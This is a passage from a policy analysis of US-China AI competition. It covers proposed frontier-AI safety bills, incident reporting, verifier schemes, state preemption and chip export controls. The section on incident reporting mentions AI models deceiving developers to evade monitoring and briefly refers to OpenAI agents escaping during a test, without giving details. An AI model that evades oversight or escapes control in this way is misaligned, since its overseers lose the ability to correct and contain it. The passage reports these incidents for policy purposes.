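Some Chinese companies have also announced greater ambitions than their government has. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has long said that the company's goal is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told the company's annual cloud conference that such AI would be only a beginning and the ultimate aim was superintelligence. Alibaba sells the computing services that superintelligence would require, so Wu had a commercial reason to say this, as American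 executives do when they make similar claims. Rendall and colleagues mention an NBC News report from that October about Chinese talk of superintelligence, but only in a footnote.

Compute use is also inconclusive evidence of what Chinese developers want. The largest Chinese training runs fall well short of the American bill's compute threshold. This could reflect modest aims, but the developers would be short of chips even if they all wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. A better test would be how they used a sudden increase in supply, such as the Nvidia H200 chips that Washington has allowed into China under certain conditions. Using most of the new chips to serve customers would support the view that they want wide adoption, while using them for much larger training runs would support the view that they are pursuing superintelligence.

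On the evidence so far, the Chinese government seems interested mainly in AI adoption, though at least two leading companies say they want more than that. Beijing's priorities could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to race if American leaders keep insisting that it is.

### What they say about losing control

Chinese officials have expressed concern about AI escaping human control, increasingly in terms a Western safety researcher would recognise. Xi's January warning about AI spiralling out of control could equally have referred to political control or to control of the AI systems themselves, but the May policy on agents and the internet regulator's September warning were clearly about the systems.

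China also signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, in which governments warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Earlier that year, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed a statement, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The concern therefore isn't limited to the West, though we can't tell from their signatures how much these scientists influence policy.

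Actions are stronger evidence than statements, and China's record of action is weaker than its statements. Its established rules mostly cover content and data and don't limit the size of models. Chinese leaders appear to treat loss of control as a problem for engineers and inspectors to manage during development, which is also roughly the position of the Trump administration and most American companies. This gives reasonable grounds to expect China to adopt tests and security measures, but not to expect it to join a pause.

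### Whether China would follow or exploit American restraint

China introduced its early AI rules mostly for domestic reasons, at a time when the United States had no binding federal rules for AI developers. This counts against the claim that Beijing will always refuse to burden its own companies during a competition, but it also suggests that American rules wouldn't have much influence on Chinese ones.

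According to the Carnegie Endowment's history, Chinese leaders loosened control over AI when they felt behind and tightened it when they felt confident, so an American slowdown that narrowed the gap might lead Beijing to regulate more strictly. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a hostile and capable follower also becomes more careful when it draws level. But Washington could hardly adopt a rule for this reason, since it would have to give up its lead in the hope of a response it couldn't enforce.

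The distillation campaigns and smuggled chips suggest that Chinese developers use whatever advantages they can get. After Anthropic withheld Mythos, Chinese companies kept publishing the weights of their best models, including GLM-5.3. That model is well behind the best American ones at hacking, so its developer may have considered it safe enough to release. Even so, Anthropic's restraint didn't establish a norm that Chinese companies felt bound to follow.

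Biological weapons are the most worrying precedent. President Richard Nixon renounced them unilaterally in 1969. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them, then secretly expanded its own programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that it did some of the work in "closed cities" that were missing from most maps. Nixon's decision didn't make the United States much weaker, because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. A country that stopped developing AI would give up something it values much more. Frontier training also requires large data centres, which are harder to hide than a laboratory, though an outsider can't easily tell what the chips inside are doing.

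OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are the closest thing to a test of how a rival responds in AI. Chinese developers didn't visibly gain from them, but the pauses were short and involved only one company. On this evidence, China would most likely respond to a modest American testing rule by continuing much as before. There is little reason to expect it to copy the rule or rush to exploit a delay of a few weeks. China would be much more tempted to exploit a long American pause, but it has never faced one.

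### Whether slowing the leader slows the follower

American rules that China ignores might still slow its AI development if its developers depend on American discoveries. They read American papers, train their models on the outputs of American ones and learn from released products which ideas are worth trying. If American developers pause, Chinese developers have to find the next ideas themselves, which takes longer. Opponents of a pause reply that China still has published methods to work through and can use the time to overtake the United States.

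A simple calculation helps to compare these arguments. Suppose the leader moves forward by one month of progress each month and has a steady lead of eight months. The follower would progress at a fraction a of the leader's speed without anyone to copy. Copying adds to its speed in proportion to the lead G, because a longer lead means more to copy, so its speed is a + kG. For the lead to stay at eight months, a + 8k must equal 1. If the leader then stops completely, the lead after t months is

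G(t) = (8 + a/k) × exp(−kt) − a/k

The table shows the result for followers that depend on copying to different degrees. In the row with a = 0, the follower can only copy.

| Follower's speed without copying (a) | Its progress during a six-month pause | Lead remaining after six months | Length of pause before it draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 months | 3.8 months | Never |
| 0.2 | 4.5 months | 3.5 months | 16 months |
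| 0.5 | 5.0 months | 3.0 months | 11 months |
| 0.8 | 5.6 months | 2.4 months | 9 months |

Slowing the leader also slows the follower, but not by much at first. Even a pure copier makes 4.2 months of progress during the pause, compared with six months without it, because it is still learning from what the leader did earlier. During a one-month pause the effect is almost too small to notice, so a government should assume that delaying training by a month shortens the lead by about a month.

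The calculation supports the opponents of a long unilateral pause, because any follower that can do its own research eventually catches up. Chinese laboratories have this ability, as their published innovations show. How fast they would progress without a leader to copy is unknown, but a pause of nine months to a year could plausibly end the American lead. The follower would slow down after overtaking, with nobody ahead to copy, but the United States would already have lost its lead.

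The lead can also grow back. When the leader resumes development after a pause, a follower that relies on copying falls behind again, because the smaller gap leaves it less to copy. With a = 0.5, the leader recovers half of the lost ground in about 11 months, assuming nothing else has changed in the meantime. If China used the pause to build data centres or improve its own chips, the lead would settle at a lower level than before.

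Copying matters most when a developer finishes a model but doesn't release it. A Chinese company can't train on the outputs of a model it can't use, while the American developer can continue its research and may use the model to help. A hold on release could therefore lengthen the lead in unreleased models even as it shortens the lead in products. The effect would be weaker if the methods leaked through papers or departing employees, and it would disappear if a spy stole the weights. A hold on training, by contrast, gives the follower more time to copy the same models.

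## Choosing obligations for companies that build frontier models

Duties to disclose, test and secure models mostly don't interfere with training, while halting it gives a follower more time to copy the leader. A government with a close rival therefore has good reason to rely on those duties and reserve the power to stop training for emergencies. The most detailed American proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), roughly follows this plan. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's sponsors as three Republicans and three Democrats, and its date of introduction as 23 July.

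Two weaker federal measures already exist. Trump's June order offers a voluntary 30-day review to developers whose models do well on classified hacking tests, and requires no licence for release. In September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord. The accord consists largely of voluntary steps, such as internal and external safety audits, but leaves room for later regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

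A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, focuses on shutting systems down. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

| Measure | Companies covered | Main duties | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Volunteers whose models have strong hacking skills | Early access for the government | None |
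| White House Accord | Signatories | Internal and external safety audits | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers that train above 10^26 operations | Risk plans, incident reports, audits, licensed verifiers | Secretary of Commerce, before any harm |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Operators of systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million the year before | A working means of shutdown, incident reports | Homeland Security Department, after an incident |

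The main attraction of a voluntary scheme when a rival is close is that it can slow a country down only as much as its companies agree to. But a company that fears losing to a competitor can withdraw just when a review matters most. Another gap in the June order is that it selects models by hacking skill and ties the government's access to their release, so the government may never see a model that is dangerous in biology, or one that a company keeps for its own use.

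### Which developers to cover

The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run, and the law covers a company as soon as it begins to train such a model. Duties increase with the size of the company and its affiliates.

| Developer | Size over the previous 36 months | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | A public report with each new model, incident reports |
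| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published risk framework, a yearly audit, registration, reports on internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Under the tiers, smaller companies avoid the most expensive duties. Suppose compliance costs $25 million a year, which is Scott Alexander's guess for testing at OpenAI. That would be 7.5 percent of the AI budget of a company at the lower limit for large developers, which spends about $333 million a year on AI. For a company at the lower limit for very large developers, it would be 0.75 percent. The smaller company would probably pay less than OpenAI, but some of the cost is the same for every company.

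If only big firms can afford to comply with the rules, smaller developers will either keep their models just under the threshold where the rules apply or sell themselves to larger competitors. French companies similarly avoid growing past 50 employees. Either response would weaken the country's position against a rival. A country with only one or two frontier developers loses more ground when one of them has to stop.

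A fixed compute threshold goes out of date because developers need less compute every year to reach a given level of ability. If better methods make each operation three times as effective a year, the figure used earlier for illustration, then matching today's 10^26-operation model after t years takes

10^26 / 3^t operations

which is about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. The threshold may already be too high. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is below it, so OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025 might have escaped the bill altogether. Distillation makes the problem worse. The bill counts the compute that goes into training and modifying a model, but not the compute behind another model whose outputs the developer trains on.

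The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. This power would help if cheaper computing brought harmless models under the law. If dangerous models became cheaper too, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the threshold.

A threshold of 10^26 operations would apply to American companies but not to their Chinese rivals, whose largest training runs fall well short of it. Chinese models of nearly the same ability would be free of these duties even in the American market. An American law could instead adopt the European threshold of 10^25, which would cover the largest Chinese runs, and rely on the spending tiers to protect small domestic firms. Enforcement would still be hard, because Washington could put pressure on American companies that host a Chinese model but could not recall copies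 that people had already downloaded.

A threshold in dollars, as in the AI Kill Switch Act, has much the same weakness, because $100 million buys more computing each year. To be covered by the bill, a system must also have earned $500 million in the previous year. If a new model counts as a new system, it would be exempt at release, when people know least about it.

A better rule would use compute to identify most developers before training and let officials add any model that performs as well as the covered ones, as the European Commission can. Officials have to test models that the law doesn't cover to know when the threshold has failed. CAISI already does this with Chinese models. If an uncovered model trained with 10^25 operations matches the covered ones in hacking or biology, the threshold is out of date.

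### What developers must disclose

Under the bill, large developers would have to write, publish and follow a risk framework. The framework would have to explain how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release or to use internally, how it protects unreleased weights and how it responds to incidents. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The model could do so by helping someone make a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

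The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum contents for the frameworks. Without these minimums, a company could comply by promising very little. A developer that broke its own framework would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

Publishing safety reports carries some risk when the rival is close, because Chinese engineers can read them too. A detailed account of a test may show them which abilities are within reach or which safeguards to attack. The bill lets developers redact trade secrets, safety mechanisms and anything that affects national security, as long as they explain the omission and send the Under Secretary the full text. A company could also use redactions to hide weak results, and officials would notice only if they had time to compare the two versions. When they register, large private developers must also name anyone who owns 5 percent or more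 of the company. This protects the American lead more directly, because it would help the government notice investment from a rival.

Every frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Such incidents include theft of model weights, loss of control of a model, and deception by a model to evade its developer's monitoring. If someone's life is in immediate danger, the company would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

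OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack two days before both House bills appeared, and the attack is a useful test of their wording. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The FRONTIER Act would probably cover the attack as a loss of control, though the bill doesn't define that phrase. The AI Kill Switch Act probably would not cover it because, as Broadband Breakfast points out, that bill applies only to incidents outside structured testing and only to systems that a company offers to others. The attack began inside a test, and OpenAI had not released the model.

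The incident reports would be confidential, and Congress would receive only anonymised totals once a year, starting in 2028. Confidentiality hides weaknesses from a rival, but also from other American developers. The bill does not require the Under Secretary to warn Anthropic or Google about how OpenAI's agents escaped. A private warning system would make all the American companies safer without revealing anything to Beijing.

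The FRONTIER Act does more than the June order to address models that a company uses only internally. Large developers would send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and verifiers would have to examine internal use as well as released products.

But the size tiers leave a gap, because a company counts as large only if it has revenue as well as high spending. An independent laboratory could spend billions of its investors' dollars on a powerful model, use it only for research and sell almost nothing. It would have to report critical incidents, but it would not have to produce a risk framework, undergo an audit or report on internal use. Congress could close this gap by counting any company with high spending as large. Until it does, the warning sign would be a serious incident involving a model that the company had never told the government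 about.

### Who should test

A government can let companies test their own models, require them to hire outsiders, or do the testing itself. Companies know their models best but have a reason to be lenient. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. That difficulty is a reason not to rely on a company's own account, but outside examiners would face it too.

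Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its framework. A very large developer would also retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The verifier would see unredacted records and, at least every six months, send a report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it would correct any faults.

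A company would not have to wait for any of this before releasing a model, so the scheme would use up very little of the lead. But a dangerous model could spread for months before the next regular report. The bill reduces this risk by requiring an extra report within seven days when a verifier finds that new abilities have invalidated its earlier approval.

Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company could argue that staying ahead of China is one of those benefits, and the bill leaves open whether it is. If verifiers accepted this argument, they might tolerate more danger as China narrowed the gap. Regulations should specify whether staying ahead counts as a benefit, because private verifiers have no special competence in foreign policy.

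The verifiers would also start late. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would have to hire a verifier only from a year after the first suitable organisation got its licence. If officials used the full 180 days, assessments would start no sooner than about 18 months after the law passed. Well before then, Chinese developers would probably have matched the American models that existed when the law passed. Government testing under the June order could cover part of the gap, but only for companies that agreed to it.

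The most obvious weakness of the scheme is that each company would choose and pay its own auditor and verifier. Only a handful of companies are likely to count as very large, so a verifier that lost one of them might lose a large share of its income. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the securities the banks were selling.

The bill has some protection against this. Auditors' pay can't depend on their findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Verifiers must show that they are independent of the industry, and the Under Secretary can order a new assessment to check their findings. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be unsafe, but it would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct.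 Without some immunity, few organisations might accept the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. But verifiers with immunity have less reason to fear lawsuits, so the bill has to rely mostly on the threat of losing a licence to keep them careful.

Verification may be failing if verifiers almost never find a serious fault, especially when government testers or outside researchers keep finding them, or if developers change verifiers after a critical report. The regulator could prevent much of this by choosing each developer's verifier and paying it from a levy on all developers.

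Government testers do not rely on AI companies for business, and they can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and enemy hackers. According to Crowell & Moring, Senator Mark Warner has proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, lead a process to test and verify models. However, a government office may struggle to pay enough to hire people whom AI companies want, and an administration that constantly talks about winning a race may not welcome bad results. The most sensible division is probably for government experts to test models for hacking and weapons skills while private verifiers examine company procedures.

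Any outside examiner also gives a rival another place it could steal from. The FRONTIER Act lets a company require its yearly auditor to work on the premises and bar it from copying material, for reasons that include national security. For verifiers, who would have access all year, the Act allows only measures tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A small verifier may be an easier target for Chinese intelligence than OpenAI is, so it should face security rules at least as strict as the auditor's.

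### Who may stop a model

The FRONTIER Act gives a verifier 72 hours to inform the Secretary of Commerce after it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Because the 72 hours don't start at the first warning sign, a verifier that took a month to reach that conclusion could still meet the deadline. The Secretary may also act without a referral.

The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order requires only a preliminary judgment and lasts up to 45 days. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Anyone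 who breaks an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators can go to prison for up to ten years.

If the Secretary used both periods in full, a company could lose 135 days before the order came up for renewal, which is longer than the shortest serious estimate of the American lead. But if the next American developer is only a month behind the stopped company, the country loses about a month of its lead, however long the order lasts. The power would threaten the whole lead only if the Secretary used it against all the leading companies at once.

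An order can also protect a lead. The Secretary could base it on particular missing safeguards, for example by forbidding further training until the company had secured its weights. An order also covers later models that the developer trains largely on the stopped model's outputs, so the company can't distil the model and continue under another name. The order would not bind a Chinese company that had already copied those outputs.

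Companies have good reason to fear such a power. Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a mistaken or vindictive Secretary could stop a company for 45 days. The Secretary is a political appointee and could act without the agreement of the Under Secretary, who has the technical staff. In return, the bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. That protects companies from improvised orders, but could leave the government without an alternative if the Secretary refused to act.

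While the United States is competing with China, the more likely failure seems to be that the Secretary of Commerce refuses to order a company to stop. Trump cancelled the signing of a voluntary review in May, citing the American lead, so his Secretary would need unusual independence to stop an American company for four months. If companies kept stopping on their own, as OpenAI did twice in 2026, and the Secretary never issued an order, that would probably mean the power was too hard to use.

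The AI Kill Switch Act would require operators to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. The act's penalties are higher, at up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A shutdown is easier to justify after an incident than when officials must prove that one is about to happen, so fewer orders would be mistaken and less time would be wasted. But a shutdown after an incident can't recover stolen weights or withdraw instructions for a weapon. For such dangers, the FRONTIER Act's power to act before an incident is worth the greater risk of error.

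### State laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the main state safety laws for frontier developers. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the federal proposal of June as remarkably similar to all three in its requirements for transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers. SB 53 makes large developers publish their plans for catastrophic risks. It usually gives them 15 days to report a serious incident, while the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Only the Illinois law requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). IAPP notes that the state laws cap penalties at between $1 million and $3 million, which a very large developer could easily pay.

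The administration has tried to displace state laws without waiting for Congress. Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, set up the Justice Department task force and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission has no authority to do this.

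Political pressure may have achieved more than these legal arguments. Utah's HB 286 would have required safety plans and incident reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It passed a House committee unanimously, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though CCIA asked for a veto.

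Congress is divided over whether states may set stricter AI rules than federal law does. The Great American AI Act, a draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June, would have displaced for three years state laws on how companies build models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's criticism that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers warned that the industry would use the preemption clause in court against state protections.

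The sponsors then spent seven weeks consulting and narrowed the clause, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, rules on use, protections for children or states' own purchases of AI. The clause is narrower than the June version but would last longer because it has no expiry date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, though a state could argue that duties already in force aren't "new".

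The wording would also leave a gap between state and federal rules, because the bill does not delay overriding state laws but gives large developers a year to publish their frameworks. The verifiers would start even later. Companies could therefore face weaker duties for at least a year after the bill passed. Congress could avoid this by keeping state rules in force until their federal replacements were ready.

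The best argument for a ceiling on state rules is that a single state could reduce the whole country's lead over its rival. If New York required a 90-day hold before release, for example, it could have this effect, yet New York's lawmakers are not responsible for national defence. The compliance burden is a weaker argument, because the three state laws are so similar that one compliance programme can meet most of their demands. The argument against a ceiling is that an administration preoccupied with China may write weak rules or fail to enforce them. State laws would then provide some protection, and they would barely reduce the lead as long as they concern disclosure and audits.

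Congress could accept both arguments by setting a floor for disclosure, audits and incident reports, and reserving for the federal government any rule that delays or blocks training or release. The FRONTIER Act as introduced comes close to doing the opposite. It would override the low-cost state duties, along with requirements for outside approval, but it doesn't mention a simple state ban or pause on training. Courts might still strike down such a ban for conflicting with the federal scheme, but companies couldn't be sure they would.

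### The bill after the midterms

On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both houses, Trahan published an outline that turns the clause into a floor, so that "more protective" state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which laws are more protective. That could be hard to judge if, for example, a state demanded faster incident reports but easier audits. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. These requirements would cover the most important kind of internal use, and if they applied to companies without revenue, they would also close the gap in the size tiers.

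The new version had lost some Republican support. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote of the full House in December. The original bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, but it lapses when the new Congress meets in January, so someone will have to reintroduce it. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership that month, is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure that also includes a floor.

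AP found no consensus in early December on preemption or on which ideas should go into a final law. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework, which covers children, electricity costs, copyright, censorship and education. That might win Trump's signature, but those subjects don't include catastrophic risk. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that disclosure and third-party auditing already had support from both the large developers and safety advocates. These duties also delay developers the least in competing with China, so they are the most likely part of the bill to pass. The power to stop a model and the treatment of state laws will be harder to agree on.

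## Export limits, guarded sites and state-run projects

Countries limit chip exports, or set up government programmes to reach superintelligence first, because they have a rival. These measures would make little sense if only one country built advanced AI, though audits and incident reports would still be worth having. Most measures of this kind are meant to lengthen a country's lead, and chip limits could affect that lead far more than any testing rule now before Congress.

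### Selling chips to China

Lau and colleagues report that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 dates from 2024 and is a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Trump refused to let the company sell to China. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. An exporter must show that the sale won't reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that independent testers in the United States have checked the chips. According to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*, Chinese buyers may import at most half as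 many chips as Nvidia sells in the United States, and the American government takes up to a quarter of the revenue.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had defended an earlier sale by saying the chip was only Nvidia's "fourth-best". AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* gives the critics' reply that even old American chips are better than new Chinese ones. The H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's 910C, the best Chinese chip, and 50 percent more memory bandwidth. Developers can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, so the number sold matters as much as the model. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the important question is whether China gets a few hundred thousand chips of this class or several million.

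Export licences are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a legal power to publish them. The Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that companies had asked to send 3.4 million advanced chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the Commerce Department had approved 879,868, about a quarter. Tencent was to get 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, though the Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies. None of the approved chips had been shipped by May. Nvidia told Reuters, in *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China, but it is unclear whether any were shipped after May and before it stopped.

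### What the chips are worth in months

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants strict limits, has published the most detailed forecasts of what such sales would do. Its *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated how much compute each country would add during 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. If China smuggled in 4 percent of American output, roughly its share in 2024, the ratio would fall to between 11 and 12. Large sales of the B30A, a reduced version of Blackwell, would lower it to about 2. In the most extreme case, China would add slightly more compute than the United States.

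These forecasts date from October 2025, and China never got the B30A, but they can also be used to estimate the effect the licences published in November would have had. The institute expected American companies to make chips equal to 26.1 million H100s in 2026, three quarters of which would stay in the United States. It expected China to make the equivalent of about 630,000 and smuggle in about a million. The H200 has the same processor as its predecessor, the H100, so each licensed chip counts here as one H100. The table converts the compute ratios into months of lead with the formula used earlier.

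| Scenario for 2026 | American compute added per unit of Chinese | Lead if compute grows fivefold a year | Lead if both countries also share better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 | 26 months | 15 months |
| No exports, smuggling continues | 11.7 | 18 months | 11 months |
| Smuggling, plus the 880,000 chips approved | 7.7 | 15 months | 9 months |
| Smuggling, plus the 3.4 million chips requested | 3.9 | 10 months | 6 months |
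| Large sales of reduced Blackwell chips | About 2 | 5 months | 3 months |

The figures compare one year's new chips, not all the chips each country owns, so a lead would move to these levels only if the ratio lasted for several years. If the stock of chips grew only 2.3-fold a year, the rate the institute expected for Nvidia chips in 2026, every figure in the third column would nearly double. Recent estimates of the actual American advantage in compute fall between the first and third rows. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts it at 9 to 1, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts it at roughly 16 to 1.

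In its later report on the H200, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the institute expected unlimited sales to cut an American advantage of 21 to 49 times to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The ranges are wide partly because it is uncertain whether developers will learn to train models with very low-precision numbers, which Blackwell chips process much faster. Chinese companies could use H200s to build training centres as powerful as American ones for about 50 percent more, and the institute expects Beijing to pay some of the difference.

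On the same assumptions, delivering the approved chips would shorten the lead by about three months, while a safety rule that adds 1 percent to the cost of training would shorten it by about two days. Astral Codex Ten uses this contrast to criticise people, such as David Sacks, who call safety rules a gift to China but favour selling it chips. Supporters of sales can still be consistent if they believe that sales keep China dependent on American technology. That belief needs evidence, because the loss of compute advantage is certain once the chips arrive.

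### Rented chips

A Chinese company that cannot buy an American chip may be able to rent time on one in Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how this trade grew. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, barred the sale of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but the rule didn't mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became leading importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

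On 16 November 2026, BIS issued an interim rule to limit Chinese companies' remote access to US AI chips. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this limit to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 750 H100s would need more than seven months to do the amount of computation that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Kimi K2.5. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips for modest research, but not enough to train a leading model quickly.

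National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to one data centre or several "linked" ones that share work. A company might stay within it by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected centres. This would work well for serving customers but would be awkward for a single large training run, whose chips need to exchange data constantly. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and makes sellers find out who owns a data centre's customers.

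Within days, the rule led Moonshot AI to cancel a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Samsung and TSMC stopped some deliveries of chips they make for Chinese designers, because the rule covers those chips too.

The rule may not survive a challenge in court, because it contradicts BIS's earlier advice to companies. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside export law, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. It now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also asked Congress for a law on remote access, which suggests that BIS thought it lacked the authority.

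### The chip bills

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to put three further limits into the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet voted on the bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

| Bill | Route it would close | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Buying or renting the best chips | Blocks sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and limits remote access |
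| Chip Security Act | Smuggling | Requires exported chips to have location tracking or inventory monitoring |
| MATCH Act | Making chips in China | Presses allies to restrict chipmaking machines, then applies American controls to foreign companies |

Eastland reports that the first bill's Blackwell ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues call it permanent. The version that a House committee passed in January would also have let Congress block a licence by joint resolution, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Presidents can veto joint resolutions, so blocking a sale that the president wanted would normally take two thirds of both houses. A ban written into law therefore restrains a president more than a power to block licences by joint resolution.

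A scandal in November increased support for the bills. Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. Beijing rejects the related spying allegations. The affair strengthened suspicions about smuggling, but it is irrelevant to how much a given number of chips would shorten the American lead.

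Apart from legal sales, smuggling accounts for the largest drop in the forecasts, from 31 to about 12, so location checks could be valuable. One method is to time a chip's reply to a coded request. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within two milliseconds of sending its request, the chip can't be more than about 200 kilometres away. A chip that doesn't answer may be in China or may have lost its connection, so somebody still has to investigate. The check also can't show who is renting the chip.

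Chip companies had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But just before Huang's Senate hearing in December, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign data-centre customers to use Nvidia software that can report chips' locations for American government audits. This weakens the claim that tracking can't be done, though software that a customer installs may be easier to defeat than a mechanism inside the chip.

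### Whether the limits buy time

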